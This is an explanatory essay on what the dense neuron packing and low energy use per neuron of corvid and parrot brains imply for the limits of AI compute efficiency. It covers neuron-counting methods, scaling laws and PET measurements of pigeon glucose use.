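# What Densely Packed Bird Brains Imply About the Limits of Compute Efficiency in AI

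## What bird brains are supposed to show about AI

Crows and parrots have very small brains, yet they solve many of the problems that psychologists set for monkeys and apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that ravens score close to great apes on some tests of physical and social reasoning. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, at 368.4 cubic centimetres compared with 14.5 (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*). Some writers on artificial intelligence take this gap as a clue to how little computation intelligence needs, and so to how much more efficient AI software could become.

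The birds in question are corvids and parrots. Corvids are the crow family, which includes ravens, rooks, jackdaws, jays and magpies. Parrots are a separate order that includes macaws, cockatoos and the kea of New Zealand. Primates range from lemurs to humans, but researchers mostly compare these birds with monkeys and great apes. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) puts the last common ancestor of birds and mammals at about 324 million years ago. The review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019) attributes the similar abilities of these birds and primates to convergent evolution, in which similar pressures lead distant lineages to develop similar traits independently.

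The structure of bird brains, as well as their size, made birds' intelligence surprising. Flexible behaviour depends heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of the pallium is the cerebral cortex, a layered sheet of cells, while in birds it is mainly clusters of cells. A century ago the neurobiologist Ludwig Edinger thought these clusters were primitive and gave them names such as "paleostriatum", or old striatum. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* (2016) recounts that the names lasted until an international group of experts pressed for new ones in 2005. A reviewer responded "What are you smoking?" when Irene Pepperberg began to study the cognition of African grey parrots in the late 1970s.

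### The argument in premises

The inference from birds to machines has five lines, of which the last two are conclusions:

1. Corvids and parrots match monkeys and apes on tests of cognition.
2. They do it with much less brain.
3. Less brain means less computation.
4. So intelligence needs less computation than primate brains suggest.
5. So AI has headroom: better software could get the same capability from much less computation than present systems use.

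Writers on AI who have published on birds have mostly drawn weaker conclusions than line 5. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, wanted to know whether the layered cortex is a better design than the avian pallium, neuron for neuron. Its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) sets out in advance what each answer would mean. If primates did much better than birds with the same number of neurons, evolution's main difficulty would seem to have been finding the right design, more than supplying the energy or the "hardware". If the two did equally well, at least two arrangements of brain tissue can support intelligence. In *Primates vs birds*, a shorter account of the same project, McCaslin (2019) warned that two independent solutions would not mean that brains are easy to get right, since evolution may have stumbled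 on both.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew two lessons for AI from this work in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019). The first is that researchers have no particular reason to imitate the columns of the primate cortex. The second is that if machines ever do the same thing as animal brains, their abilities may grow roughly in proportion to the computing power available. His later post in Astral Codex Ten, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (2025), discusses clever small-brained birds alongside AI models that improve as they gain parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

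Alexander's lessons are about quantity, and they are hard to reconcile with line 4. Birds pack their neurons very densely, so a small brain can hold many of them. If ability depends on the number of neurons, crows are clever because they have many, and their success is not evidence that a brain can manage with few. Some online discussions of AI go further and treat the density of bird brains itself as evidence that computation in general has much room for improvement. Only this bolder reading leads toward line 5, and it depends on line 3.

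Line 3 is doubtful as it stands because "less brain" can mean less mass, less volume, fewer neurons or less energy. A modern phone weighs far less than a 1970 mainframe and performs far more operations per second, so weight is a poor measure of how much a computer computes. Brains could also differ in how much they compute per gram. Judging line 3 therefore requires a unit of computation that applies to both brains and chips.

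### Operations, hardware and algorithms

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The quantities vary so widely that writers on AI often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The 26-fold difference between raven and chimpanzee brains is about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

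Neurons do not add and multiply stored decimal numbers, so the FLOP/s of a brain must be defined carefully. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. This definition makes sense even if nothing inside the brain resembles a FLOP. However, a computer with enough FLOP/s may still fail because it has too little memory or cannot move information to the right place quickly enough.

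A system can become more efficient in two different ways. One is to improve its hardware efficiency, the number of operations that a chip or a brain performs per joule or per gram. Suppose a program looks for one name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking each entry in order from the top, which takes up to a million comparisons. On a chip that performs a million comparisons per joule, the search uses up to one joule. On a chip that performs two million per joule, it uses up to half a joule, though the program still makes up to a million comparisons.

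The old chip can also run a new program, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats the step on what remains. Twenty comparisons are always enough, because twenty halvings reduce a million entries to one. Energy use falls to 20 millionths of a joule, a 50,000-fold improvement. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a system gets from a given number of operations. Running the new program on the new chip multiplies the two gains, for a 100,000-fold improvement.

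The same division applies to brains. The number of operations a brain performs is its mass times its operations per gram. If a gram of raven brain performed 26 times as many operations as a gram of chimpanzee brain, the two brains would do the same amount of computation, and the raven's whole advantage would be in hardware. If both performed the same number of operations per gram, the raven would use a twenty-sixth of the computation, and its advantage would be in its algorithm. We can't tell which case is true by weighing the brains, and only the second supports line 4.

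*Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the physical limits of learning machines, divides efficiency even more finely, into operations per joule, operations per unit of volume, speed, circuit size, the data needed for learning, and how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. Brain volume is directly relevant to only one of these measures. In the essay's example of a typical hardware argument, if the brain were about six orders of magnitude away from the practical limits of energy efficiency, we should expect roughly that much further improvement in chips. Such an estimate does not determine how efficient software can be.

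In AI, effective compute combines the two kinds of gain. The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a third of the computation older methods needed, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP measured against the older methods. "Better software" here includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data may account for most of the gain.

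Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better manufacturing multiplies the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms improve about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The algorithmic factor is the least settled of the three in the wider literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at two to six times a year.

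How much further algorithmic efficiency can grow matters because better software works on chips that already exist. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems write better AI software, which yields more capable systems on the same hardware. The loop cannot go past the efficiency ceiling, the highest algorithmic efficiency that any design could reach. The room left for growth also matters to regulators. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the hardware needed to reach a given capability shrinks as algorithms and chips improve, so inspectors who want to detect training that reaches that capability would have to watch a growing amount of computing equipment, or watch a large amount from the start.

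### Existence proofs and ceilings

Even a perfect count of the operations in a raven's brain would not establish an upper limit on the compute efficiency of AI. A working system shows that a certain level of efficiency is possible, but not whether a higher level is. Open Philanthropy attaches this caveat to all of Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain. The estimates are evidence that certain amounts of computation are enough, but they don't directly indicate the minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's.

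Let C be the smallest number of operations that any possible design needs to perform a task to a given standard. If an animal performs the task with N operations, then C is at most N. An animal that used fewer operations would reduce this upper bound, but no animal can establish a lower bound, because some other design might need even fewer. An animal's efficiency is therefore only a minimum for what is achievable.

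Headroom is the distance between present AI and the ceiling. If an AI system uses M operations on the task, the animal uses N, and a system at the ceiling would use C, then the AI system's headroom is the ratio M/C. Since C can't be larger than N, the headroom is at least M/N. This bound is informative only when M is larger than N. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monkey needs 1,000 units of computation for a task and a crow needs 100. The monkey is then at least one order of magnitude short of the ceiling, and a machine that uses 10,000 units has at least two orders of magnitude of headroom. But if a machine uses only 50 units, comparing it with the crow doesn't show how much headroom it has, if any.

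Line 5 does not follow from line 4, even if line 4 is true, because the fact that birds need less computation than primates does not show that AI systems are inefficient. The argument also requires the premise that present AI systems use more operations than a bird does *on the same task*. This is hard to establish because AI systems and birds seldom do the same tasks. For example, Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. No bird or ape does anything comparable, so there is no N for that task.

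A comparison between a bird and an AI system also has to use the same kind of computation for both. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about five million games of Go. A raven working on a puzzle corresponds to a trained model in use. Training would correspond to the raven's lifetime learning compute, the operations its brain performs from hatching until it is competent. A bird could easily look efficient by one of these measures and ordinary by the other.

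The opposite mistake is to treat an evolved brain as the best any designer could do. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the complexity and efficiency of the human brain are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complex and efficient things even where a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. Davidson and colleagues likewise use human learning as a first marker for training efficiency, not as its limit. They argue for gains beyond it because people spend little of their time in focused study and a brain has to satisfy biological constraints that a machine does not.

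Proving a ceiling requires an argument that covers every possible design. Such an argument exists for the list of names. A yes-or-no comparison cannot be relied on to remove more than half of the remaining candidates, so no program that works by such comparisons can guarantee to find one name among a million in fewer than twenty comparisons. The halving program is therefore at its ceiling. Hardware has a similar physical limit. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, caps the operations per joule of conventional chips. Nobody has a comparable proof for the problems that psychologists set for ravens, or for most of the work that people now give to AI.

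## How many neurons birds and primates have

Neurons carry and combine the signals in a brain, so their number is a better guide than brain weight to how much a brain can compute. It is still imperfect, because neurons differ in size, number of connections and firing rate. Most of the counts used to compare birds with primates come from the isotropic fractionator, a laboratory method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005.

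### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neurons are hard to count because brains are uneven. An anatomist who counts cells in a few thin slices may hit a crowded patch or a sparse one. The isotropic fractionator gets round this by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, used it on the forebrains of three kinds of crow and three other birds, in these steps:

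1. Preserve the brain in a formaldehyde solution, cut out the region of interest and weigh it.
2. Grind the piece in a glass tube with detergent. The cells break apart but their nuclei survive, and each nucleus stands for one cell.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, so that every nucleus shows up under the microscope.
4. Count the nuclei in at least four tiny samples of known volume, and multiply up to the volume of the whole liquid. This gives the number of cells of all kinds.
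5. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. Check 500 nuclei, and multiply the fraction that carry the antibody by the number of cells.

Birds' red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, have nuclei, which would inflate the count of other cells. The team recognised the red blood cells by their long oval shape and left them out.

In rooks, the pallium of one hemisphere weighed about 2.1 grams and contained about 572 million cells. About 72 percent of these were neurons, or roughly 410 million in one hemisphere and 820 million in both.

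The sampling error is modest. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard deviation between samples of the same liquid was typically below 10 percent of the mean. Averaging four samples halves that to about 5 percent. Estimating the share of neurons from only 500 nuclei adds an error of about two percentage points to that share.

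Systematic errors are harder to rule out. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding may damage nuclei and lower the count, and that sorting cells into types depends entirely on the stain. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, compared the isotropic fractionator with two other methods on the primary visual cortex of one chimpanzee. It gave 652 million neurons. An automated version, in which a machine counts the nuclei, gave 665 million. Stereology, the older technique of counting cells in thin slices and extrapolating, gave 695 million. The highest and lowest counts differ by about 7 percent, and some of that may be a real difference between hemispheres, since the team used the right hemisphere for the first two counts and the left for the third.

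The methods do not always agree so well. In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons in its cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain and doubled the result to get 3.2 billion. They attribute the difference to undersampling, because the earlier team had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000. That explanation is plausible but not disinterested, because Herculano-Houzel is an author of both the later whale study and the main studies of bird neurons. If the dissolving method undercounts every species by the same proportion, comparisons between species remain valid. They would be distorted only if bird and primate nuclei responded differently to the grinding or the stain.

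Differences between individuals are a larger source of error. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect animals of one species to differ by 20 to 50 percent, but their whale count comes from one animal, as do the counts for the African elephant and the brown bear. Ströckens and colleagues used four birds per species. Based on their standard errors, the standard deviation in pallial neurons within a crow species was about 16 to 24 percent of the mean. A gap of a third between two species may therefore reflect only which animals the researchers sampled, but a fivefold gap is too large to explain that way.

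### How brains grow as they gain neurons

In most mammals, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain mass rises faster than the neuron count. Researchers describe this with a power law,

M = k × Nᵃ,

where M is the mass of the cortex, N is its number of neurons, and k and a are constants that they fit to the data. If a is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give a value of 1.576 for mammals other than primates, a group that includes rodents. A cortex with ten times the neurons then has about 38 times the mass, and its neuron density falls to roughly a quarter. In primates a is only 1.087, so ten times the neurons need about 12 times the mass, and density falls by less than a fifth.

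Other brain cells, such as the glia that support neurons, stay at about the same density in small brains and large ones. The extra mass therefore comes mainly from the neurons and their fibres. A minke whale's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has 3.2 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

Parrots and songbirds, which include the crow family, scale much as primates do. Ströckens and colleagues report an exponent close to 1 for the pallium, which implies that the average neuron does not grow as the pallium gains neurons. But their neurons are smaller than those of primates to begin with.

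In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. The species were 11 parrots, 13 songbirds (including six corvids) and four other birds, according to IFLScience's *Ounce For Ounce, Birds Have More Neurons In Their Brains Than Mammals* (2016). On average, the parrot and songbird brains contained twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Güntürkün and colleagues (2024) report up to four times as many as in rodent brains.

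A rook's brain weighs between 8 and 10 grams and has 1.5 billion neurons, roughly 1.7 times as many as expected in a primate brain of similar mass. The primate estimate comes from a rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fit to whole primate brains, M = e^(−21.061) × N^1.130, where M is brain mass in grams and N is the number of neurons. For a 9-gram brain, the rule gives about 0.87 billion neurons.

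Not all birds have densely packed neurons. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) places pigeons close to the primate line. Ströckens and colleagues found about 27,000 neurons per milligram in the ostrich pallium, compared with 135,000 to 197,000 in three crow species. The ostrich's pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's but has fewer neurons.

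### Whole brains and pallia

Neurons are distributed differently in bird and mammal brains, so whole-brain totals can mislead. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and is packed with very small neurons. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The human cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but contains only 19 percent of its neurons. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie, 2018) reports that the parrot cerebellum contains 40 percent of the brain's neurons or fewer. It also reports that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron, compared with 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals.

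The African elephant is the extreme case, with 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex and about 45 times as many, some 250 billion, in its cerebellum. Its whole brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but its cortex has about a third as many.

The table therefore gives both totals. Figures with "est." are calculations, not counts.

| Animal | Brain mass (g) | All neurons (billions) | Pallial neurons (billions) | Neurons per mg of brain |
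|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 8–10 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 150,000–190,000 |
| Raven | about 15 | 2.0–2.2 (est.) | 1.2 | 130,000–150,000 (est.) |
| Grey parrot | – | 1.6 | 0.9 (est.) | – |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | up to 25 | 3.1 | 1.9 (est.) | at least 124,000 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 6.9 (est.) | 1.7 | 74,000 (est.) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 28 (est.) | 6–7.4 | 62,000 (est.) |
| Human | 1,460 | 86 | 16.3 | 59,000 |

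The whole-brain counts for the rook and the two parrots come from AI Impacts, and the human count comes from Pika and colleagues. The primate masses and most of the cortical counts come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The whole-brain totals for the macaque and the chimpanzee are estimates from the primate rule above. For a human brain, the rule gives 78 billion neurons, about a tenth below the count of 86 billion, so the two estimates are probably accurate to within a few tens of percent. The upper figure for the chimpanzee's cortex comes from Güntürkün and colleagues (2017), who cite a study of one hemisphere.

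The bird estimates depend on the share of neurons in the pallium. The 2017 review gives average shares of 55 percent for parrots and 61 percent for songbirds, compared with 19 percent for primates. The 2024 review by the same group gives 62 percent for parrots and 78 percent for songbirds. The rook's counts give a share of 55 percent, which favours the lower figures, so the table uses those. The macaw's count can be estimated more directly from the 2017 review, which says that ravens have 17 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons and macaws have 27 times as many. Since the raven has 1.2 billion, the macaw should have about 1.9 billion.

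The same arithmetic lets us check one laboratory's counts against another's. Using counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, the 2017 review reports that rooks have 11 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, which implies about 0.78 billion per rook. Ströckens and colleagues later found 0.82 billion per bird in four other rooks.

The gap between bird and primate brains depends on the measure. A chimpanzee's brain has about 30 times the mass of a raven's and about 13 times as many neurons in all, but only five or six times as many in the pallium. The gap almost disappears when the birds are compared with monkeys. A macaw's pallium has about as many neurons as a macaque's cortex, in a brain with roughly a quarter of the mass or less. A rook has more than three times as many pallial neurons as a marmoset, a small monkey with a brain of about the same size.

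AI Impacts paired the blue-and-yellow macaw with the squirrel monkey because their whole brains have 3.1 and 3.2 billion neurons. But mammals have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, so the macaw probably has more in the pallium, and the pair is not well matched on the region that matters most for flexible behaviour.

Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues point to growing evidence that the primate cerebellum works with the cortex on complex cognitive tasks. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that only the cerebellar neurons beyond the usual four-to-one ratio are used purely for sensation and movement. If they are right, a pallial count leaves out some neurons that contribute to thinking, and more of them in primates than in birds.

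### Small neurons, short fibres and flight

Much of a large brain consists of connections. In the minke whale, white matter, which is mainly nerve fibres, makes up 44 percent of the cortex's mass but contains less than 15 percent of its neurons. If a brain doubles in width, a fibre that crosses it must become twice as long. At the same thickness, the fibre takes up twice the space and its signal takes twice as long to arrive. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so doubling the thickness could offset the delay, but the fibre would then fill eight times its original volume. Thicker fibres enlarge the brain further, which lengthens the distances again.

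Neurons that connect mainly to nearby neurons avoid most of this growth. If the cells are also small, they sit closer together and the fibres between them are even shorter. *Bird brains*, a commentary on Kabadayi and colleagues' study of brain size and self-control, suggests that tight packing eases communication between neurons and may let bird brains process information faster, though the neuron counts provide no evidence about speed.

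The usual explanation for the small neurons is flight. A flying animal uses more energy at every takeoff if its brain is heavy, so selection would favour birds that fit the same number of neurons into less weight. The University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* compares this to a chip design that fits more transistors into less silicon. On that comparison, birds have improved their hardware without reducing the number of components.

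Medical Xpress' *Research gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016) raises the competing possibility that birds have kept the ancestral way of adding neurons and that mammals departed from it. The question would then be why most mammals have such large neurons, and flight might have little to do with the answer.

The ostrich cannot fly and has a low neuron density, which seems to support the flight account. But it also weighs about 100 kilograms and belongs to a lineage that split off early from most other living birds, so flightlessness is only one possible cause. Chickens don't fit a simple version of the account, because they fly little yet have about 145,000 neurons per milligram of pallium, slightly more than the hooded crow. They could, however, have inherited this density from ancestors that flew better. Measuring neuron density in more flightless birds of ordinary size would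 help separate these explanations.

### Neurons in the associative areas of crows

Pallial neurons also differ in function. Some areas of the pallium mainly receive sensory input, others mainly control movement, and associative areas between them combine information from many sources. Ströckens and colleagues proposed that corvids owe their flexible behaviour to large numbers of neurons in two associative areas, the mesopallium and the nidopallium. They compared carrion crows, hooded crows and rooks with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any living bird but no record of remarkable cognition.

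The three crow species had between 238 and 330 million neurons per hemisphere in the two associative areas combined. Ostriches had 124 million, chickens 46 million and pigeons 31 million. In the hyperpallium, a mostly visual area, crows and ostriches had about the same number, so the crows' advantage over ostriches was specific to the associative areas. In the nidopallium alone, the difference between hooded crows and ostriches was not statistically significant.

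About two thirds of forebrain neurons lie in these two associative areas in both crows and pigeons, and a slightly smaller share in chickens. Crows have more associative neurons than pigeons mainly because they have more neurons everywhere. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of associative neurons on intelligence from that of pallial neurons in general. The ostrich is the one exception, but nobody has measured its intelligence in the laboratory.

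The study also compares the crow figures with neuron counts for the primate prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex that is important for planning and control. This region has about 68 million neurons per hemisphere in a rhesus macaque and 115 million in a baboon. The team predicted slightly under 300 million for a chimpanzee, assuming that the region has 8 percent of all cortical neurons, as in other primates. The crow figures are well above those for the monkeys and close to the chimpanzee estimate.

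The comparison favours the birds, though. It counts nearly all of a crow's associative pallium but only one of the associative regions in a primate's cortex, as Güntürkün and colleagues (2024) concede. Counting all the associative areas in a chimpanzee's cortex would probably put the ape well ahead of the crows again. The crow total also includes some sensory tissue, which takes up about 7 percent of the nidopallium's volume. The borders are disputed too, because maps based on gene activity assign part of what the team counted as hyperpallium to the mesopallium. The team kept the older borders because they fit the known connections better.

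## What a bird neuron costs in energy

A neuron count doesn't measure how active each neuron is. Two brains with a billion neurons each could do very different amounts of computation if the neurons in one send three times as many signals. Sending signals takes energy, so a neuron's energy use gives a rough idea of its activity. The brain's main fuel is glucose, and researchers usually express the neuronal energy budget as the glucose a brain uses per neuron per minute.

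### The fixed budget in mammals

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, calculated this budget for three rodent and three primate species. She combined her group's neuron counts with published measurements of glucose use in awake, resting animals. A human brain uses 0.31 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, or about 468 micromoles per minute for a whole brain of 1,509 grams. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is 5.44 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute.

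The largest of the six brains had about 1,200 times as many neurons as the smallest, but energy use per neuron varied only by a factor of 1.4. It averaged 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose per minute and showed no relation to brain size or neuron density. This was unexpected because a larger neuron has more membrane to keep electrically charged and should use more energy. Herculano-Houzel concluded that mammalian neurons have a fixed energy budget whatever their size, so large neurons must save energy elsewhere, for instance by firing less often. The energy use of a whole brain would then depend only on its number of neurons.

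The average combines brain regions with very different energy use per neuron. A neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. The review *From fossils to mind* shows a similar imbalance in humans, whose cerebellum has roughly 80 percent of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10 percent of its energy. A single average works for mammals because their ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons varies little between species. Birds have a different ratio, which was already a reason to doubt that the mammalian average would apply to them.

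### Ten pigeons in a scanner

von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured the budget in pigeons, both awake and under anaesthetic. According to Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, the team injected ten birds with a radioactive substance that resembles glucose. Cells take up this tracer and start to break it down, but the process stalls after the first chemical step, so the tracer collects wherever cells are using glucose. A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner followed the radioactivity through the brain. With blood samples and a model of how fast the tracer enters and leaves the tissue, the team could calculate glucose use per gram.

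In awake pigeons the result was 27.29 micromoles per 100 grams per minute. The team then divided by the number of neurons per gram, which they took from the counts that Olkowicz and colleagues had published in 2016. This gave 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute, about a third of the mammalian average. (The abstract in the University of Cologne's repository prints both figures in millimoles, evidently a misprint for micromoles. At that rate one gram of pigeon brain would use about 13 watts, more than half the power of a whole human brain.)

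The table compares the pigeon with Herculano-Houzel's six mammals. The pigeon's neuron density is calculated by dividing its glucose use per gram by its glucose use per neuron. The last column, in picowatts (trillionths of a watt), is based on an assumed yield of 2.8 million joules per mole of glucose.

| Animal | Neurons per mg of brain | Glucose per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose per neuron (10⁻⁹ µmol/min) | Power per neuron (picowatts) |
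|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 170,000 | 0.89 | 5.20 | 243 |
| Rat | 111,000 | 0.68 | 6.10 | 285 |
| Squirrel | 85,000 | 0.60 | 7.05 | 329 |
| Macaque | 73,000 | 0.36 | 4.93 | 230 |
| Baboon | 73,000 | 0.44 | 6.00 | 280 |
| Human | 57,000 | 0.31 | 5.44 | 254 |
| Pigeon | 147,000 | 0.27 | 1.86 | 87 |

Among the mammals, tissue with more neurons per milligram generally uses more glucose per gram. But pigeon tissue, which is almost as densely packed as mouse tissue, uses slightly less glucose per gram than human tissue. If pigeon neurons each used as much glucose as the mammalian average, the tissue would use about 0.85 micromoles per gram per minute, three times the measured rate.

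Two parts of the method could bias the result. The neuron density was measured in different pigeons from those scanned, and if it was 20 percent too high for the scanned birds, their neurons would appear to use about a sixth less energy than they do. The tracer may also behave differently in birds. *Behavioral neuroimaging in birds using PET* (2019) reports that the tracer steadily drains from the bird brain after an early peak, perhaps because bird cells reverse the first chemical step more readily than mammalian cells do. An analysis that ignored the drainage would underestimate glucose use. A model of the tracer's movement can allow for it, but the estimate then depends on how accurate the modelled rates are. Neither problem seems likely to account for a threefold difference, though a second measurement by another method would be reassuring.

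The mix of neurons has the opposite effect. Birds like pigeons have about 0.7 pallial neurons for each cerebellar one, compared with 0.26 in mammals, and in mammals the pallium uses more energy per neuron. If neurons in each region used as much energy in pigeons as in mammals, the pigeon's mix would make its average neuron use about 1.8 times as much energy as a mammal's. With the mix held equal, a pigeon neuron could therefore use less than a fifth of the energy of a mammalian one. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the rest of the brain and assumes that energy use per neuron in each region is the same in all mammals.

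The factor of three compares averages over whole brains. *The myth of the metabolic baseline*, a 2026 review, incorrectly describes it as a comparison between neurons in the bird pallium and neurons in the mammalian cortex. The average mammalian cortical neuron uses about eight times as much glucose as the average pigeon neuron, but that comparison is unfair to mammals because the pigeon's average includes its cerebellum.

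### From pigeons to ravens

Claims about "birds" in this literature are based on pigeons. Güntürkün and colleagues (2024) write that birds can sustain so many pallial neurons because they are fuel efficient, and cite the pigeon measurement. The final report on the DFG research project *Structures of bird brains and their relationship to cognitive capacity, metabolic costs* lists low energy use per neuron among the building blocks of complex cognition in birds. Yet pigeons learn abstract rules more slowly than crows do. If pigeon neurons use as little energy as crow neurons, low energy use can't explain why crows are cleverer, and could only explain how a crow feeds so many neurons.

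No comparable figure for a crow or a parrot appears to have been published since 2022. Von Eugen told Scientific American that she was particularly interested in measuring chickens, crows, parrots and crocodiles. The work described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Scientists Pinpoint Growth of Brain’s Cerebellum as Key to Evolution* (2024) used PET on eight birds, but they were again pigeons, and the aim was to compare 26 brain regions at rest and after ten minutes of flight. Crows may also be harder to measure. *Rapid 18F-FDG Uptake in Brain of Awake, Behaving Rat and Anesthetized Chicken* describes very fast loss of tracer from starling brains and cites an earlier study that found the same in crows.

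With that gap in mind, we can estimate the power of a raven's brain:

1. One pigeon neuron uses 1.86 × 10⁻¹⁵ moles of glucose per minute.
2. At 2.8 million joules per mole, that is 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ joules per minute.
3. Dividing by 60 seconds gives about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
4. A raven has up to 2.2 billion neurons, so its brain would use about 0.2 watts.

If raven neurons used as much energy as the average mammalian neuron, a raven's brain would use 0.6 watts. The lower estimate may be slightly too low even if corvid neurons use as much energy as pigeon neurons, because songbirds have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than pigeons do. If energy use per neuron varies as much between bird brain regions as between mammalian ones, correcting for this would raise the estimate by about a sixth.

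A human brain, at 468 micromoles of glucose per minute, uses about 22 watts, or roughly 110 times as much as the raven's. A chimpanzee is a better comparison, since ravens are said to match chimpanzees. With an estimated 28 billion neurons and the average mammalian energy use per neuron, a chimpanzee's brain would use about 7.6 watts, or 40 times as much as a raven's. It has only about 30 times the mass, so the raven's advantage is larger in energy than in brain mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain would use about 0.27 watts, compared with 1.5 watts for a macaque's, although the two have about the same number of pallial neurons.

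By these figures, a bird matches a primate while using far less energy. Line 3 of the argument, that a smaller brain does less computation, is still unresolved, because a neuron that uses less energy may do just as much computation.

### Cheaper signals or fewer signals

In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), Onur Güntürkün, one of the researchers on the pigeon study, says the team expected bird neurons to use less energy because they are small, but was surprised by how much less. A small neuron has less membrane, so it uses less energy to keep the membrane charged and to recharge it after each spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its fibre. But small neurons don't use as little energy in mammals. Mouse tissue has more neurons per milligram than pigeon tissue, yet a mouse neuron uses 2.8 times as much energy as a pigeon neuron. Density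 is only a rough guide to cell size, since a mouse has a larger share of tiny cerebellar neurons than a pigeon, but those neurons use the least energy of any in a mammal, so they lower the mouse's average.

Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that the difference in energy use per neuron is "exactly the math you'd expect" given the difference in density. This makes sense if a gram of brain uses about the same amount of energy in any animal, so that packing in more neurons leaves less for each. Pigeons, macaques and humans roughly fit that pattern, but rodents don't, and her own 2011 results showed that in mammals, energy use per gram rises in proportion to the number of neurons. The pigeon result is better read as an exception to that mammalian rule than as a consequence of it.

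Birds also have warmer bodies than mammals. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* (Yu, Hill and McCormick, 2012) explains how warmth can save energy. During a spike, sodium ions flow into the neuron and then potassium ions flow out. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and the neuron has to pump out extra sodium afterwards. At higher temperatures the sodium channels shut sooner, which reduces the overlap. In the paper's model of a fibre in the mammalian cortex, about four times the minimum sodium entered at 18°C, compared with 1.41 times the minimum at 37°C.

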